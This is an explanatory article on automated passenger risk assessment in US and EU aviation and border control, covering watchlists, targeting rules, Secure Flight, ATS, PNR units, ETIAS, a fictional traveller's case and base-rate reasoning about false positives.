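# Automated Risk Assessment of Air Travellers: Who Decides, What Can Be Explained and How Travellers Respond

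## From the officer's questions to checks on passenger data

Automated risk assessment of air travellers uses computers to sort passengers into those who can pass with routine checks and those whom officials should stop, question or search. The computers use data that airlines collect when people book and check in, so most of the sorting happens before the passenger arrives. Governments use the sorting to protect aircraft from attack and to decide whom to examine at the border. The United States began in the late 1990s, and European states followed. In most cases an officer still meets the traveller, but a list, a rule or a statistical model may already have selected that person for a longer examination.

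### One traveller at the desk

When a visitor arrives at a European airport from outside the EU, a border officer has to follow the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for its external border. The officer must establish that the visitor has a valid passport, a visa if one is necessary, a credible purpose for the trip and enough money for it. The officer must also check that no alert in a shared European database bars entry and that the visitor poses no threat to security or public health.

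The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Fundamental rights at airports* (2014) describes how officers carried out such checks in 2012 at five large airports: Charles de Gaulle, Fiumicino, Frankfurt, Manchester (where the Code did not apply) and Schiphol. Officers asked visitors about the purpose and length of their stay, their final destination and their family. A visitor who needed a visa might also have to name a sponsor, a hotel or a place of study. The officer compared the answers with the visa, looked at the passport under ultraviolet light and, if it came from an unfamiliar country, called up a specimen. On average this took between one and five minutes. Baiyun Gao, writing for the border-technology vendor Securiport, gives a lower figure of "perhaps 30 to 60 seconds" per traveller in *Why border security is moving beyond the checkpoint*. Gao cites no measurement, and a vendor has an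 interest in making the desk look overstretched. However, the EU agency timed checks on non-EU nationals, which are more thorough than those on EU citizens, so the two figures may not conflict.

Officers rely on much that is not in the passport. The agency asked 223 border guards which signs helped them to recognise, before any conversation, a person trying to enter irregularly. Nearly all named behaviour during the check (98 percent) and on the way to the counter (96 percent). Fewer named nationality (90 percent), ethnicity (79 percent) or clothing (72 percent). Every guard who answered at Schiphol found ethnicity helpful, compared with 57 percent at Manchester. The agency warns that its samples were too small to be representative. The survey recorded what officers believed to be useful and did not test whether the signs work. At four of the five airports, shift leaders spoke of intuition,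 and one at Schiphol called it a "gut feeling" and could not describe it further.

A gut feeling is hard to justify, but at a desk others can ask the officer about it. At Schiphol the first officer called a colleague to take over the longer check and could explain what seemed wrong. If doubts remained, the case went to the shift leader and then to a chief immigration office, which asked probing questions and compared similar cases before deciding. (At Charles de Gaulle, Frankfurt and Manchester the same officer did both checks, so this safeguard was weaker.) Officials could ring a hotel or host to confirm the visitor's account. Visitors who were refused entry received a form stating the reasons.

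In practice, officers often explained too little. Of 35 interviewed passengers who complained of unacceptable treatment, 23 also felt they had not learned enough about why officers were checking them. The agency advised that guards should always explain the grounds for a further check. The older method still had the advantage that the person who knew the reason for a check was usually present and free to give it.

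That changes when the reason comes from a computer, as GAO's *Traveler Inspections* (2023) illustrates. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for the US Congress, and its report concerns Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects people entering the United States. Supervisors at seven ports of entry told the auditors that travellers may ask why an officer picked them for further inspection. However, CBP staff generally may not give specifics if the choice was based on law-enforcement data or other sensitive information. Some computer-generated marks, which CBP calls "lookouts", also require the officer to send the traveller for further inspection. The officer then carries out a decision that he or she did not make and may be unable to discuss. About 4 percent of all travellers at US air and land ports went to further inspection in fiscal years 2017 to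 2021. CBP's broad categories for these referrals (41 percent admissibility, 40 percent baggage, 19 percent agriculture) do not separate lookouts from an officer's own suspicion.

### Passenger data and what authorities do with them

Airlines supply authorities with two kinds of data. Advance passenger information (API) is passport and flight data: name, date of birth, nationality, document number, flight times and the airport where the journey began. Airlines send it once check-in closes. A passenger name record (PNR) is the airline's booking file, with the itinerary, contact details, travel agent, means of payment, seat and baggage. Airlines create these files for commercial purposes, and the contents vary by passenger. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights points out that passengers provide the PNR details themselves and that nobody verifies them. API is therefore a fairly reliable record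 of who is on the aircraft, while a PNR gives clues, some of them wrong, about how the person arranged the trip.

Authorities can compare these data with a watchlist, a list of identified people they want stopped, searched or watched. They can also apply a targeting rule, which selects anyone whose data fit a pattern written by officials. A hypothetical rule might select anyone who , within two days of departure, paid cash for a one-way ticket on a route that smugglers have recently used. The rule needs no prior suspicion of the individual. GAO reports that, under CBP's procedures, "high-risk" travellers include people about whom the government holds no derogatory information directly linking them to terrorism.

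A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning system that estimates risk from past cases. The software derives the pattern from records of earlier travellers and what became of them, rather than using one written by an official. It usually gives each traveller a risk score, which is a number or grade, whereas a list or rule gives a yes or a no. A score can be harder to explain. An official with permission can read out the rule about cash and one-way tickets, but a score may combine hundreds of small weights that its users cannot put into a sentence.

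A flag is any automated output, from a list, a rule or a score, that marks a traveller for further attention. If a human reviewer examines the flag and passes it on for action, it becomes a verified match. The traveller may then face secondary screening, meaning an extra search or a longer round of questions. (Border agencies speak of "secondary inspection" or a "second-line check".)

A false positive is a flagged traveller who is not the kind of person the system is meant to find. Someone who pays cash because her bank card was stolen fits the invented rule above, so she is a false positive even though the software worked as intended. Watchlist false positives usually occur because a traveller shares a name with someone on the list. The match can also be correct but the listing mistaken, and comparing names more carefully will not correct that error.

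### Identity and risk, aircraft and borders

*Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems that check identity from systems that assess risk. An automated passport gate, a familiar example of an identity check, tests whether the passport is genuine, compares the traveller's face or fingerprint with the data on the chip, and confirms that the traveller has permission to cross. If the comparison fails, an officer checks by hand. A mistake is usually easy to demonstrate, since the traveller either is or is not the person in the passport. Risk assessment predicts what a traveller might do, and the traveller has few ways to prove that prediction wrong.

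Aviation security and border control are separate tasks. Aviation security protects the aircraft and covers both domestic and international passengers. Border control decides who and what may enter a country. The Congressional Research Service's *Border Security* explains that US inspectors examine every person for citizenship and admissibility. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) handles aviation security and CBP handles border control, so a passenger cleared by one agency may still attract the other's attention.

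| | Is this the person? | What might this person do? |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation security (in the US, TSA) | Staff compare the passenger with an identity document at the checkpoint | TSA compares passenger details with watchlists before the airline issues a boarding pass |
| Border control (in the US, CBP) | A camera or an officer compares the traveller with the passport photograph | CBP compares passenger data with watchlists and targeting rules before arrival |

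Watchlist matching does not fit neatly into this scheme. It checks identity (is this passenger the listed person?), but the result matters only because an agency has already judged the listed person to be a risk.

### From CAPPS to European passenger data

The first US airline system of this kind was the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), which dates from the late 1990s. Airlines, not the government, were responsible for prescreening and checkpoint screening, under Federal Aviation Administration rules, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 3*. CAPPS scored passengers on their reservation data and also picked some at random. The passengers it chose, called selectees, had their checked bags screened for explosives or kept off the plane until the selectee had boarded. At the security checkpoint, selectees were screened like everyone else.

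On 11 September 2001, ten of the nineteen hijackers were selectees, two of them because of inadequate identification. One had checked no bags, so his selection had no effect. This is weak evidence that CAPPS could predict who was dangerous, because some selections were random and no public figure shows how many ordinary passengers it selected that morning. It does show that the value of a flag depends on what officials do next. Under the rules at the time, a flag triggered a search for bombs in luggage, and the hijackers had brought none.

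After the attacks Congress created TSA, which took over CAPPS and planned a much larger successor. CAPPS II would have covered every ticketed passenger, added home address, telephone number and date of birth to the booking data, and checked all of this against government and commercial databases. It would have coded each passenger green for ordinary screening, yellow for extra screening, or red for no boarding and a referral to the police. TSA never disclosed how it would calculate the score behind the colour. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) urged Congress to reject the plan as an intrusion on privacy that would do little to make flying safer. TSA cancelled it in the summer of 2004.

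The successor, Secure Flight, at first only matched passengers' names against government lists. Each airline had previously done this for its own passengers, with uneven results. A 2004 statute required the Department of Homeland Security, to which both TSA and CBP belong, to take over the matching. Congress also held back the new programme until the department could show, among other things, that travellers would have a way to appeal and that errors in the data would not produce large numbers of false positives. TSA issued the final rule in October 2008, began with some domestic airlines in 2009 and covered all carriers by the end of 2010. In 2010, following the attempted bombing of a Northwest Airlines flight in December 2009, the programme also returned to risk assessment and began to select some people who were on no list.

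At the border, CBP's Automated Targeting System, which analyses cargo as well as people, also dates from the late 1990s. The public first learned that it assessed travellers from a notice published in November 2006 in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. Civil-liberties groups objected that people could neither see nor correct their assessments, which the government proposed to keep for forty years. In 2010 the department finalised rules exempting the system from parts of the Privacy Act, including those on access to records.

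In Europe, a 2004 directive required airlines to send API to the state of arrival. The European Commission proposed a law on PNR in 2011, and while legislators argued over whether it was necessary and proportionate, member states set up their own systems. The EU adopted the PNR Directive in 2016. Airlines now send booking data to a Passenger Information Unit, the national office in each EU state that analyses them. Yang and colleagues note that the directive covers flights into and out of the EU, and that all member states but one have extended collection to flights within the EU.

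### Why governments moved the assessment earlier

Officials and vendors most often give limited time as the reason. API and PNR data reach the authorities before the passenger does, which according to Gao gives the authorities hours to prepare and lets officers concentrate on the travellers who need attention. The vendor's claim of hours is plausible for a long flight but less so for a short one, at least for data that carriers send only after check-in.

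Passenger numbers strengthen the argument, because no plausible number of officers could question so many people at length. More than 220 million people used the five airports in the EU agency's study in 2012. GAO's *International Air Passengers* (2005) found that arrivals in the United States cleared inspection within 45 minutes on average, that passengers on some flights waited much longer, and that passenger volume was among the main causes. The European Commission presented its "Smart Borders" proposals as a way to handle growing traffic without necessarily hiring more border guards. The Entry/Exit System, part of that programme, replaces passport stamps with automated records of faces, fingerprints and crossings. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights gives its start date as 12 October 2025 and cites an estimate of about 300 million recorded crossings a year.

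The remaining argument is that officers make mistakes and judge travellers inconsistently. GAO's *Border Security* (2007) reported that CBP turned away over 200,000 inadmissible foreigners in fiscal year 2006 but, by its own estimate, let in several thousand inadmissible people and other violators, partly because some officers did not verify each traveller's nationality and admissibility. Auditors who returned months after CBP had taken corrective action still found weaknesses. In the European survey, a traveller's ethnicity evidently counted for more at one airport than at another. Lawyers can review a written rule in advance, unlike an officer's hunch, and the rule applies to everyone whose data fit it.

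This argument is reasonable but weaker than its proponents sometimes suggest. Officers who skip required questions need better supervision, which a computer that selects travellers by their bookings does not provide. The 2007 audit also did not compare officers with software. GAO observed that CBP's performance measures did not gauge how well it caught violators, so there was no baseline for judging an improvement. Vendors concede some of these problems. Gao acknowledges that a risk score can penalise a traveller because of poor data, biased historical patterns or a carrier's incomplete submission, and that a false positive can lead to detention or a missed flight.

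Moving the assessment away from the desk also makes it harder to say who decides. It could be the agency that listed a name, the official who wrote a rule, the reviewer who passed on a flag, or the officer who stops the traveller. That officer may not know the reason for the stop, and colleagues who do may not be allowed to give it. Travellers have to respond without being able to learn what triggers the system, whether by changing how they book and what they carry, seeking redress, or deciding not to fly.

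## What official documents show about how a passenger is flagged

US federal agencies must publish a privacy impact assessment when they build or substantially change a system that holds personal data. With these assessments, a few audits and the text of EU legislation, an outsider can reconstruct most of the steps between a booking and a search, but the targeting rules are secret. An assessment describes how an agency intends its system to work, so where an outside audit exists, it is better evidence of how the system actually works.

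### The Automated Targeting System

The fullest public account of CBP's Automated Targeting System (ATS) is the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), to which the department has since added sections on new uses. ATS compares travellers with the Terrorist Screening Database, the government's consolidated list of known or suspected terrorists, and with records of wanted people and outstanding warrants. It also looks for alerts in TECS, a CBP database that holds lookouts and inspection records. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, agencies may nominate US citizens and residents for the terrorist database because they are suspected of terrorism themselves or because they associate with suspected terrorists.

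A person who appears in none of these records can still match a targeting rule. CBP bases its rules on officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. Some rules apply uniformly, while users of the system define others for a particular operation or a local enforcement effort. The rules serve many purposes because CBP enforces more than 400 statutes on behalf of over 40 agencies. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, notes that the rules may concern anything from contraband farm products to terrorism.

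ATS also offers what DHS calls a federated query, a single search across many databases. An officer enters a passenger's name and receives a combined view of the records without logging into each system. The results help the officer decide what a flag means and can reveal further reasons for interest, but the search does not flag anyone by itself.

ATS draws its data from many sources. It is the official store for PNR data, and it keeps copies of advance passenger information, visa and travel-authorisation records, border crossings, student-visa data, some criminal records and the Social Security Administration's file of deaths. It consults other databases without copying them, including Interpol's and those of commercial data brokers. DHS acknowledges that analysts therefore rely on information that may be out of date or wrong, and that this risk "cannot be fully mitigated". ATS passes on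 corrections almost immediately, but only after somebody has noticed the mistake and corrected the original record.

While preparing the 2017 assessment, CBP discovered that ATS was keeping copied records for 15 years, even when the original system required earlier deletion. A record that should have been deleted could therefore have contributed to a flag.

ATS has also come to hold more data. A commenter on the rule that exempted ATS from parts of the Privacy Act feared that officers would note the title of a passenger's book during a search and hold it against the passenger later. DHS replied in the rule, *Privacy Act of 1974* (2010), that ATS did not keep the results of secondary screening, which went into TECS. By 2017, the passenger module of ATS held a copy of TECS data on secondary inspections, so officers can see an earlier stop when the same person next travels.

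In December 2019, DHS added facial images to the comparison. Up to 24 hours before departure, CBP uses the passenger data to gather existing photographs of the people on a flight, mostly from passports, visas and earlier border crossings. Software compares these with photographs attached to watchlist entries, lookouts and warrants, and can find a match even when the name and date of birth differ. An officer must then check the match manually, and DHS states that CBP takes no adverse action on a facial match alone. CBP may have no photograph of some first-time visitors and Canadians, so it compares them by name only.

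The officer sees all of this on a screen called Unified Passenger. Older versions of ATS showed matches from different databases separately. Unified Passenger uses software to work out which records belong to the same person and merges them into one profile. This saves time, but if the software wrongly joins two people's records, the officer sees a single traveller who looks more suspicious. DHS concluded that the new screen created no new privacy risk in the kind of information it showed, because officers could already see each record. That reasoning is weak on errors, because a merged profile can mislead officers in a way that separate records do not.

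CBP officers review each rule match to confirm that the agency still has an interest in the person. They work at the National Targeting Center, CBP's central vetting office, or in analytical units at the ports of entry. Under the new screen they record a result for every piece of derogatory information, whereas before they could record one result for the traveller as a whole. If the reviewer passes the match on, an officer may send the traveller to secondary inspection on arrival. In some cases officers expect to find the traveller inadmissible, so CBP recommends before departure that the airline refuse boarding.

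### Rule matches, scores and models

ATS scores cargo shipments by adding up weighted rules, and in some places it automatically puts a shipment on hold if the score passes a threshold. But DHS's 2017 assessment states that travellers identified by ATS targeting scenarios "are not assigned scores". DHS had given the same answer in 2010 to a commenter who expected ATS to create "security ratings" for citizens.

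Suppose a rule selects passengers who booked within two days of departure and are flying on a certain route. Someone who booked three days ahead does not match, even if other details of the trip look odd. A scoring system might instead give 10 points for a late booking, 15 for the route and 5 for a new passport, and flag anyone with 20 or more. A passenger on that route with a new passport would then be flagged even without booking late. Scores also let an agency rank passengers and examine only as many as its staff can handle. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many people are flagged, and can change that number without changing the points. Whoever writes a rule sets the pattern and the cut-off together.

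Critics have continued to refer to traveller scores. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, writes in *Automated Targeting System* that another DHS database takes in "risk assessment" scores from ATS, but these could be scores for people or for cargo. DHS specifically denies scoring travellers in two legal documents seven years apart, and explains where scores do exist. It is therefore more likely that ATS matched travellers with rules and did not give them scores, at least up to 2017.

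However, the denial may matter little to a traveller, because a person who matches a rule undergoes the same secondary inspection as someone with a high score would. DHS itself also calls the process a "traveler risk assessment".

It is harder to establish whether predictive models have since been added to the rules. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) summarises the inventory of AI systems that DHS published in January 2026. The inventory lists 238 uses, including 83 at CBP, 49 of those in law enforcement. DHS's law-enforcement entries include a "Passport Anomaly Model" and "Anomaly Detections". These names suggest software that looks for unusual cases, but do not show whether it ranks air passengers by risk. Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official, spoke in the podcast *Securing the Border* of using machine learning "in our targeting models", but did not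 specify whether those models target travellers or cargo.

Older evidence suggests that DHS wanted such models for passengers. The Intercept (2018) reported that the department had hired DataRobot, a private firm in Virginia, to develop models that would better identify high-risk passengers. DHS planned to give the software to foreign airports for free. The contract shows only what DHS intended, and the software was for other governments, so it does not show that CBP scores travellers today.

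The inventory is also an imperfect source. Nextgov reports that the department's inspector general found 66 uses missing from the department's earlier reporting. FedScoop, which covers government technology, found that DHS later revised some entries. For example, DHS lowered the risk category of a CBP identity tool for travellers without giving a justification, and deleted the sections on managing risk. According to Just Security, DHS has classed some AI uses as not affecting people's rights because a human reviews the output. A model that advises an officer may therefore get less scrutiny than its influence warrants. The public record shows that CBP uses machine learning in some kind of targeting, but outsiders can't tell from it how much this affects which passengers CBP stops.

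### Secure Flight and the boarding pass

TSA gave passengers scores in its own system, Secure Flight, mainly to find those who needed less screening. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) is the most detailed account of that system. GAO's auditors examined internal documents and interviewed staff, but DHS and the Justice Department had sensitive details removed from the public version. Parts of the account are now out of date, but the basic exchange between airline and government remains. Papers, Please! (2026), a campaign website hostile to the system, still describes a process in which the airline may not issue a boarding pass until it receives a permission message for that passenger and flight.

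About 72 hours before departure, the airline sends TSA each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender, along with the itinerary and a booking reference number. If someone books later, the airline sends the data as soon as it has them. It also sends passport details where available, and any number the passenger has from a redress or trusted-traveller programme. The file contains much less than a PNR, with no payment details or telephone number.

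Secure Flight then works through several steps:

1. Software compares the passenger with the No Fly List, whose members may not board, and the Selectee List, whose members must undergo enhanced screening. Both are subsets of the Terrorist Screening Database.
2. It removes people on TSA's Cleared List, who have shown through the redress process that they are not the listed person. They must give their redress number when they book.
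3. TSA analysts examine the remaining possible matches, if necessary with classified sources.
4. If doubt remains on certain lists, the airline receives a "passenger inhibited" message and cannot print the boarding pass. At the airport it sends further details or telephones TSA to resolve the match.

The software has to allow for small differences in spelling, and someone must decide how large a difference to accept. Accepting larger differences catches more listed people but also stops more people who merely have similar names. TSA set up a Match Review Board, with members from several departments, to monitor the system's performance and recommend changes. The board met 51 times between March 2010 and August 2013. Its members never see the passengers, but a small change in the matching can determine whether someone has trouble at check-in.

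Since 2011 TSA has also used an Expanded Selectee List. It adds everyone else in the Terrorist Screening Database for whom the government has a full name, a full date of birth and a "reasonable suspicion" of links to terrorism. TSA leaves out less complete records because they would match too many innocent passengers.

Other passengers receive enhanced screening because they match a rule. TSA analysts read current intelligence, identify factors that may indicate a higher risk and turn them into rules. TSA sends the rules to CBP, which has more data on international passengers and runs them in ATS. CBP returns a list of the people who match, and TSA applies further criteria to produce a second, narrower list. Secure Flight treats everyone on either list as a selectee. DHS's civil-rights, privacy and legal offices review the rules every quarter but have no say in individual matches.

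One such rule became public in a political dispute. HSGAC Minority (2025), a response by minority members of the Senate's homeland-security committee to its chairman, describes an "affiliate" rule in Quiet Skies, a TSA programme for travellers who matched rules. One passenger matched because her reservation contained information linked to a known or suspected terrorist, who had booked her flight. TSA said that the match was automated and that no official had influenced it. Under the standard procedure, software or staff cleared such a passenger after three encounters or 20 days, whichever came first. DHS ended the programme in June 2025, according to *DHS terminates Quiet Skies watchlist program* (Bielby, 2025).

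If TSA's description is correct, an automated match can lead to an enhanced search before any official has examined the individual case. DHS's assurance that officers review matches applies to CBP's own use of ATS, not to every search that begins with an ATS rule.

Secure Flight also selects some passengers at random. A redress number resolves confusion with a listed person, but it does not exempt the holder from random selection.

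TSA began using the scores in 2011, when it tested PreCheck, a program that gave trusted passengers expedited screening. It first assessed certain frequent flyers, and in October 2013 it extended the scoring to all passengers it had not already marked as high risk or placed on a PreCheck list. The score determined how likely a passenger was to receive expedited screening on that flight, so someone could keep her shoes on for the outbound flight and have to remove them for the return. By March 2013, TSA had also adapted the software to identify high-risk passengers from their scores, but officials told GAO that they had no immediate plans to use it that way. The later public evidence reviewed here does not show whether TSA has since done so.

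By 2014 TSA was returning one of four results to the airline: eligible for expedited screening, cleared for standard screening, selectee, or do not board. TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008), the regulation that set up the exchange, calls this a "boarding pass printing result". DHS planned to add a code to the same message showing whether an international traveller had a valid ESTA, the online authorisation that visitors from visa-waiver countries need, so one message could carry the decisions of two agencies.

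The airline prints a mark, commonly the letters SSSS, on a selectee's boarding pass. At a US airport, a TSA document checker compares the pass with the passenger's identity document and reads or scans the mark. A screener then pats the passenger down and searches inside bags, electronics and shoes, or tests them for explosives. GAO found that staff had sometimes applied the wrong level of screening and that TSA had no regular process for finding out why. The mark shows which procedure to follow, but not which list, rule or random draw produced it.

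### Passenger Information Units in the EU

The EU's PNR Directive assigns both the automated comparison and the human review to the Passenger Information Unit (PIU) of the member state concerned. The airline sends the PIU the booking data it already holds, once between 24 and 48 hours before departure and again when the flight closes, but does not decide who is suspicious.

The PIU's software compares the data with police databases, including records of people and objects that authorities are looking for. It can also apply predetermined criteria, the directive's term for targeting rules. The PIU sets and regularly reviews these criteria with the authorities that will use the results. The criteria must be specific and proportionate, and may not be based on characteristics such as race, religion or political opinion. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled out self-learning systems for setting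 or changing them. The PIU may process the data only to deal with terrorism and a list of serious crimes, which is a narrower purpose than CBP's.

When the software reports a match, a PIU staff member must examine it individually and can either discard it or pass the data to a competent authority, such as the police or customs. The directive permits states to second officers from those authorities to the PIU, so the reviewer may come from the same service as the person who acts on the result. The police or border officer then decides whether to question, search or arrest the traveller, but may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the automated processing.

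This procedure is clearer than the American one about when a flag becomes a verified match. The directive specifies who must review a match before anyone acts on it. It gives little guidance on how long the reviewer should spend, how much evidence is enough, or what the officer at the airport should learn about the reason for the match. A national PIU could send the full reasons or only a request to check a passenger, and the traveller would notice no difference.

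### ETIAS and the decision before the booking

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) would move the assessment earlier still. It is for visitors who do not need a visa for short stays and resembles the American ESTA. ETIAS is not yet in operation, so what follows describes the law, Regulation 2018/1240, rather than practice.

Applicants will fill in an online form with their identity, passport, place of residence, education and occupation, and answer questions about past convictions and other matters. The central system will compare the answers with EU, Europol and Interpol databases and with a dedicated watchlist. It will also apply screening rules, which the regulation describes as an algorithm for profiling. These rules look for combinations of characteristics that the authorities associate with security risks, illegal immigration or epidemic disease. They may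 use only age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and type of occupation.

The European Commission will define the risks using statistics and information from member states. The ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of the EU border agency Frontex, will turn them into specific indicators after consulting a board of national representatives and Europol. Officials at the Central Unit will therefore write the rules in the ordinary sense, but the Commission will already have chosen which statistics count as evidence of risk.

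If the comparison produces no hit, the software will issue the authorisation automatically. After a hit, staff of the Central Unit have 12 hours to check whether the data correspond to the applicant. If they confirm the hit or doubt remains, the file goes to a national unit in the responsible member state, which assesses the applicant and issues or refuses the authorisation. The unit may not refuse automatically because of a screening-rule hit, so a refusal needs a human decision. Refused applicants receive the grounds and can appeal.

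An automatic approval still depends on human choices. If the Central Unit defines an indicator narrowly, more applicants pass without anyone reading their forms. An authorisation does not guarantee entry, because a border guard will examine the traveller on arrival under the ordinary rules.

### One passenger and many decisions

Marina, a fictional Brazilian engineer who lives in São Paulo, is due to attend trade fairs in Lisbon and New York. An events organiser books the flights for her whole group and enters his own telephone number as the contact. Marina does not know that a US agency has placed him on the terrorist watchlist. This example assumes that ETIAS is already running and that TSA still uses a rule like the one from Quiet Skies.

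She applies for ETIAS and for a US visa. Her age, occupation and residence match no European screening rule, so the software issues the authorisation without an official reading her form. The US State Department sends the data from her visa application to ATS, and DHS reports that it has no derogatory information about her. A consular officer then grants the visa.

Before the flight to Lisbon, the airline sends Marina's booking to the Portuguese PIU. Marina matches one of the PIU's criteria, which was written to find drug couriers and selects late bookings on this route with a short stay. An analyst sees that a dozen engineers booked together for the dates of a trade fair and discards the match. Nobody tells Marina, and she has no reason to suspect that anything happened.

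Secure Flight finds Marina's name on no list for the flight to New York either, but this time she is selected for extra screening. The full booking has also gone to CBP, where ATS applies TSA's rule about contact details that belong to a listed person, and the organiser's number matches. CBP returns Marina's name to TSA, Secure Flight sends the airline a selectee result, and the airline prints the mark on her boarding pass. At a foreign airport the airline must ensure the right level of screening, so in Lisbon a contractor may search her on TSA's behalf with no TSA officer present.

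Meanwhile a CBP analyst examines the link. She could decide that a shared telephone number on a group booking means little, but she cannot rule out a closer connection, so she arranges for an officer in New York to question Marina. The officer asks who paid for the trip and how she knows the other passengers. Marina answers truthfully, and after an hour the officer admits her.

| Choice | Who makes it | When |
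|---|---|---|
| Which telephone number goes into the booking | The organiser | Weeks before the flight |
| Whether the organiser belongs on the watchlist | The nominating agency and the centre that maintains the list | Possibly years before |
| Whether a shared contact detail is suspicious | TSA's rule author, subject to quarterly review | Before Marina books |
| How strong a link is enough, and when a match expires | Whoever sets the rule's threshold and time limit | Before Marina books |
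| Whether to print a marked boarding pass | The airline, which must follow TSA's result | At check-in |
| Whether the match justifies questioning | The CBP analyst | Before arrival |
| Whether to admit her, and after what questions | The CBP officer in New York | At the airport |

Only the official who makes the choice in the last row has met Marina. That choice matters because the officer can accept her explanation and let her go. But the officer did not select her, and no single decision in the chain amounted to "stop Marina". She is a false positive even though the organiser supplied an accurate number, the rule worked as its author intended and the analyst was cautious. She could not fix this by correcting her name or passport data, because they were already right.

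The chain also has two different human safeguards. In Lisbon, an analyst stopped a weak match before it affected the traveller. On the American side, the match led to an airport search whatever the CBP analyst concluded. A statement that "a human reviews every flag" would have to specify which flag, which human and whether the review comes before or after the search.

### Why the officer may be unable to explain

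Suppose Marina asks the officer in New York why she was stopped. Of the obstacles to an answer, official documents describe secrecy best. Under DHS's procedures, a traveller of any nationality can obtain her own PNR, but not the targeting rules, their results or the related intelligence. CBP may waive this restriction in individual cases. CBS News reports that the authorities will neither confirm nor deny that a person is on the terrorist list, and will not disclose the suspicion behind an entry. Marina could therefore receive a copy of the booking containing the organiser's number without learning that the number mattered.

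One reason for this secrecy is that smugglers who knew a rule selected bookings made within two days of departure could avoid it by booking earlier. Explaining to Marina why she was flagged might also warn the organiser that he is on a list. These are stronger reasons for withholding the exact rule than for saying nothing about the grounds. An officer could mention a problem with the booking's contact details when doing so would not alert a suspect.

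Complexity is a separate obstacle, because a score built from many small weights can be too complex to explain even when no law forbids an explanation. The available evidence suggests that this problem is smaller in ATS than public discussion of "black boxes" implies. A rule about shared telephone numbers, for example, is easy to state. The officer withholds it from Marina because it is secret, so replacing every model with a simple rule would not help her. The software that joins records in Unified Passenger is more likely to be too complex to explain, since an officer may see that it has linked two records without seeing why.

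Officers may also lack the technical knowledge to interpret what they see. DHS describes FBI training for officers who compare photographs, which should help them recognise a bad facial match. It would not teach them how a threshold affects the number of false matches, or why record-linking software goes wrong more often with certain names. An officer without that knowledge could still repeat a reason the system displays, but would find it difficult to judge whether the reason is a good one. The size of this problem is unknown, because official documents give far more detail about officers' access rights than about their understanding of the software.

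The remaining obstacle is that several agencies hold the reasons for a flag. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, counts at least 22 mechanisms that can lead to extra screening or a refusal to let someone travel, only some of them related to the terrorist watchlist. The staff found that some of these layers are redundant by design, so a traveller may clear one and still face another. A TSA screener who sees a selectee mark would have to ask Secure Flight where it came from. If it came from a rule, TSA wrote the rule and CBP found the match, but the decisive record might belong to an intelligence agency.

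The merged screen in ATS, called Unified Passenger, only partly solves this. It shows officers only the records their role entitles them to see, and searching a database they can't access returns nothing. This protects travellers from curious officials, but it also means that the officer facing Marina could look up her file, find her booking and visa, and see no record of the organiser's listing.

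## What probability and game theory predict

Marina was a false positive, although nobody in the chain had made an obvious mistake. Probability theory explains why such cases are common when a system screens for a very rare kind of person. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, covers how people may change their behaviour when they expect to be assessed. Neither theory can establish how often a real system errs, because the results are only as reliable as the numbers and assumptions behind them.

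### Why most flags are false

Suppose 100 million passengers fly in a year and 100 of them are offenders of the kind a system looks for. The base rate, the share of travellers who are offenders, is then one in a million. If the software flags 90 percent of the offenders and 0.1 percent of the innocent travellers, it will flag 90 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is correct.

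Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(offender, given a flag) = P(flag, given an offender) × P(offender) ÷ P(flag)

= (0.9 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0009

The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways a flag can arise, from an offender or from an innocent traveller. Innocent travellers account for most of the total because there are so many of them. The flag is still strong evidence, since an offender is 900 times as likely to trigger it as an innocent person. But before the flag, the odds against any given passenger being an offender were a million to one, and dividing them by 900 leaves them at about 1,100 to one.

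People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. *Why EU passenger surveillance fails its purpose* (2019), published by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, illustrates it with a city of a million people, 100 of them terrorists, and a system that misclassifies 1 percent of the terrorists and 1 percent of everyone else. The system flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 other people, so the chance that a flagged person is a terrorist is just under 1 percent, not the 99 percent many readers would expect.

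EDRi's conclusion that better accuracy cannot solve the problem goes too far. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of innocent people, about half of its flags would be correct, although booking data may not support such precision. The base rate depends on what the authorities are looking for. If 10,000 of the 100 million passengers were drug couriers, and the software's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 12 would be correct. A system can therefore be of some use against smuggling but produce almost only false positives when officials use it to look for terrorists.

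A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. Software that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9999 percent of the passengers in the first example correctly but find no offenders. A meaningful accuracy claim has to give both the share of offenders the system misses and the share of innocent travellers it flags.

### The estimate of 500,000 a year

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) puts the expected number of false positives in the EU at 500,000 a year, based on a single assumed accuracy figure of 99.9 percent for the PNR system. This implies about 500 million assessed journeys a year. That is a reasonable order of magnitude, since Eurostat figures in the same article imply some 99 million passengers on flights into and out of the EU in the first quarter of 2024.

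The 99.9 percent, however, is an assumption. Wernick and colleagues credit the estimate to Korff (2024), *Did the PNR judgment address the core issues raised by mass surveillance?*, and to EDRi's article, which contains the example of the city but not the figure of 500,000. In an earlier commentary, Douwe Korff, a human-rights lawyer and critic of the PNR Directive, wrote of "tens, perhaps hundreds of thousands" of innocent travellers wrongly labelled as possible terrorists or criminals (Korff, 2021). The width of that range shows how little anyone outside the authorities knows. The directive does not require member states to report error rates.

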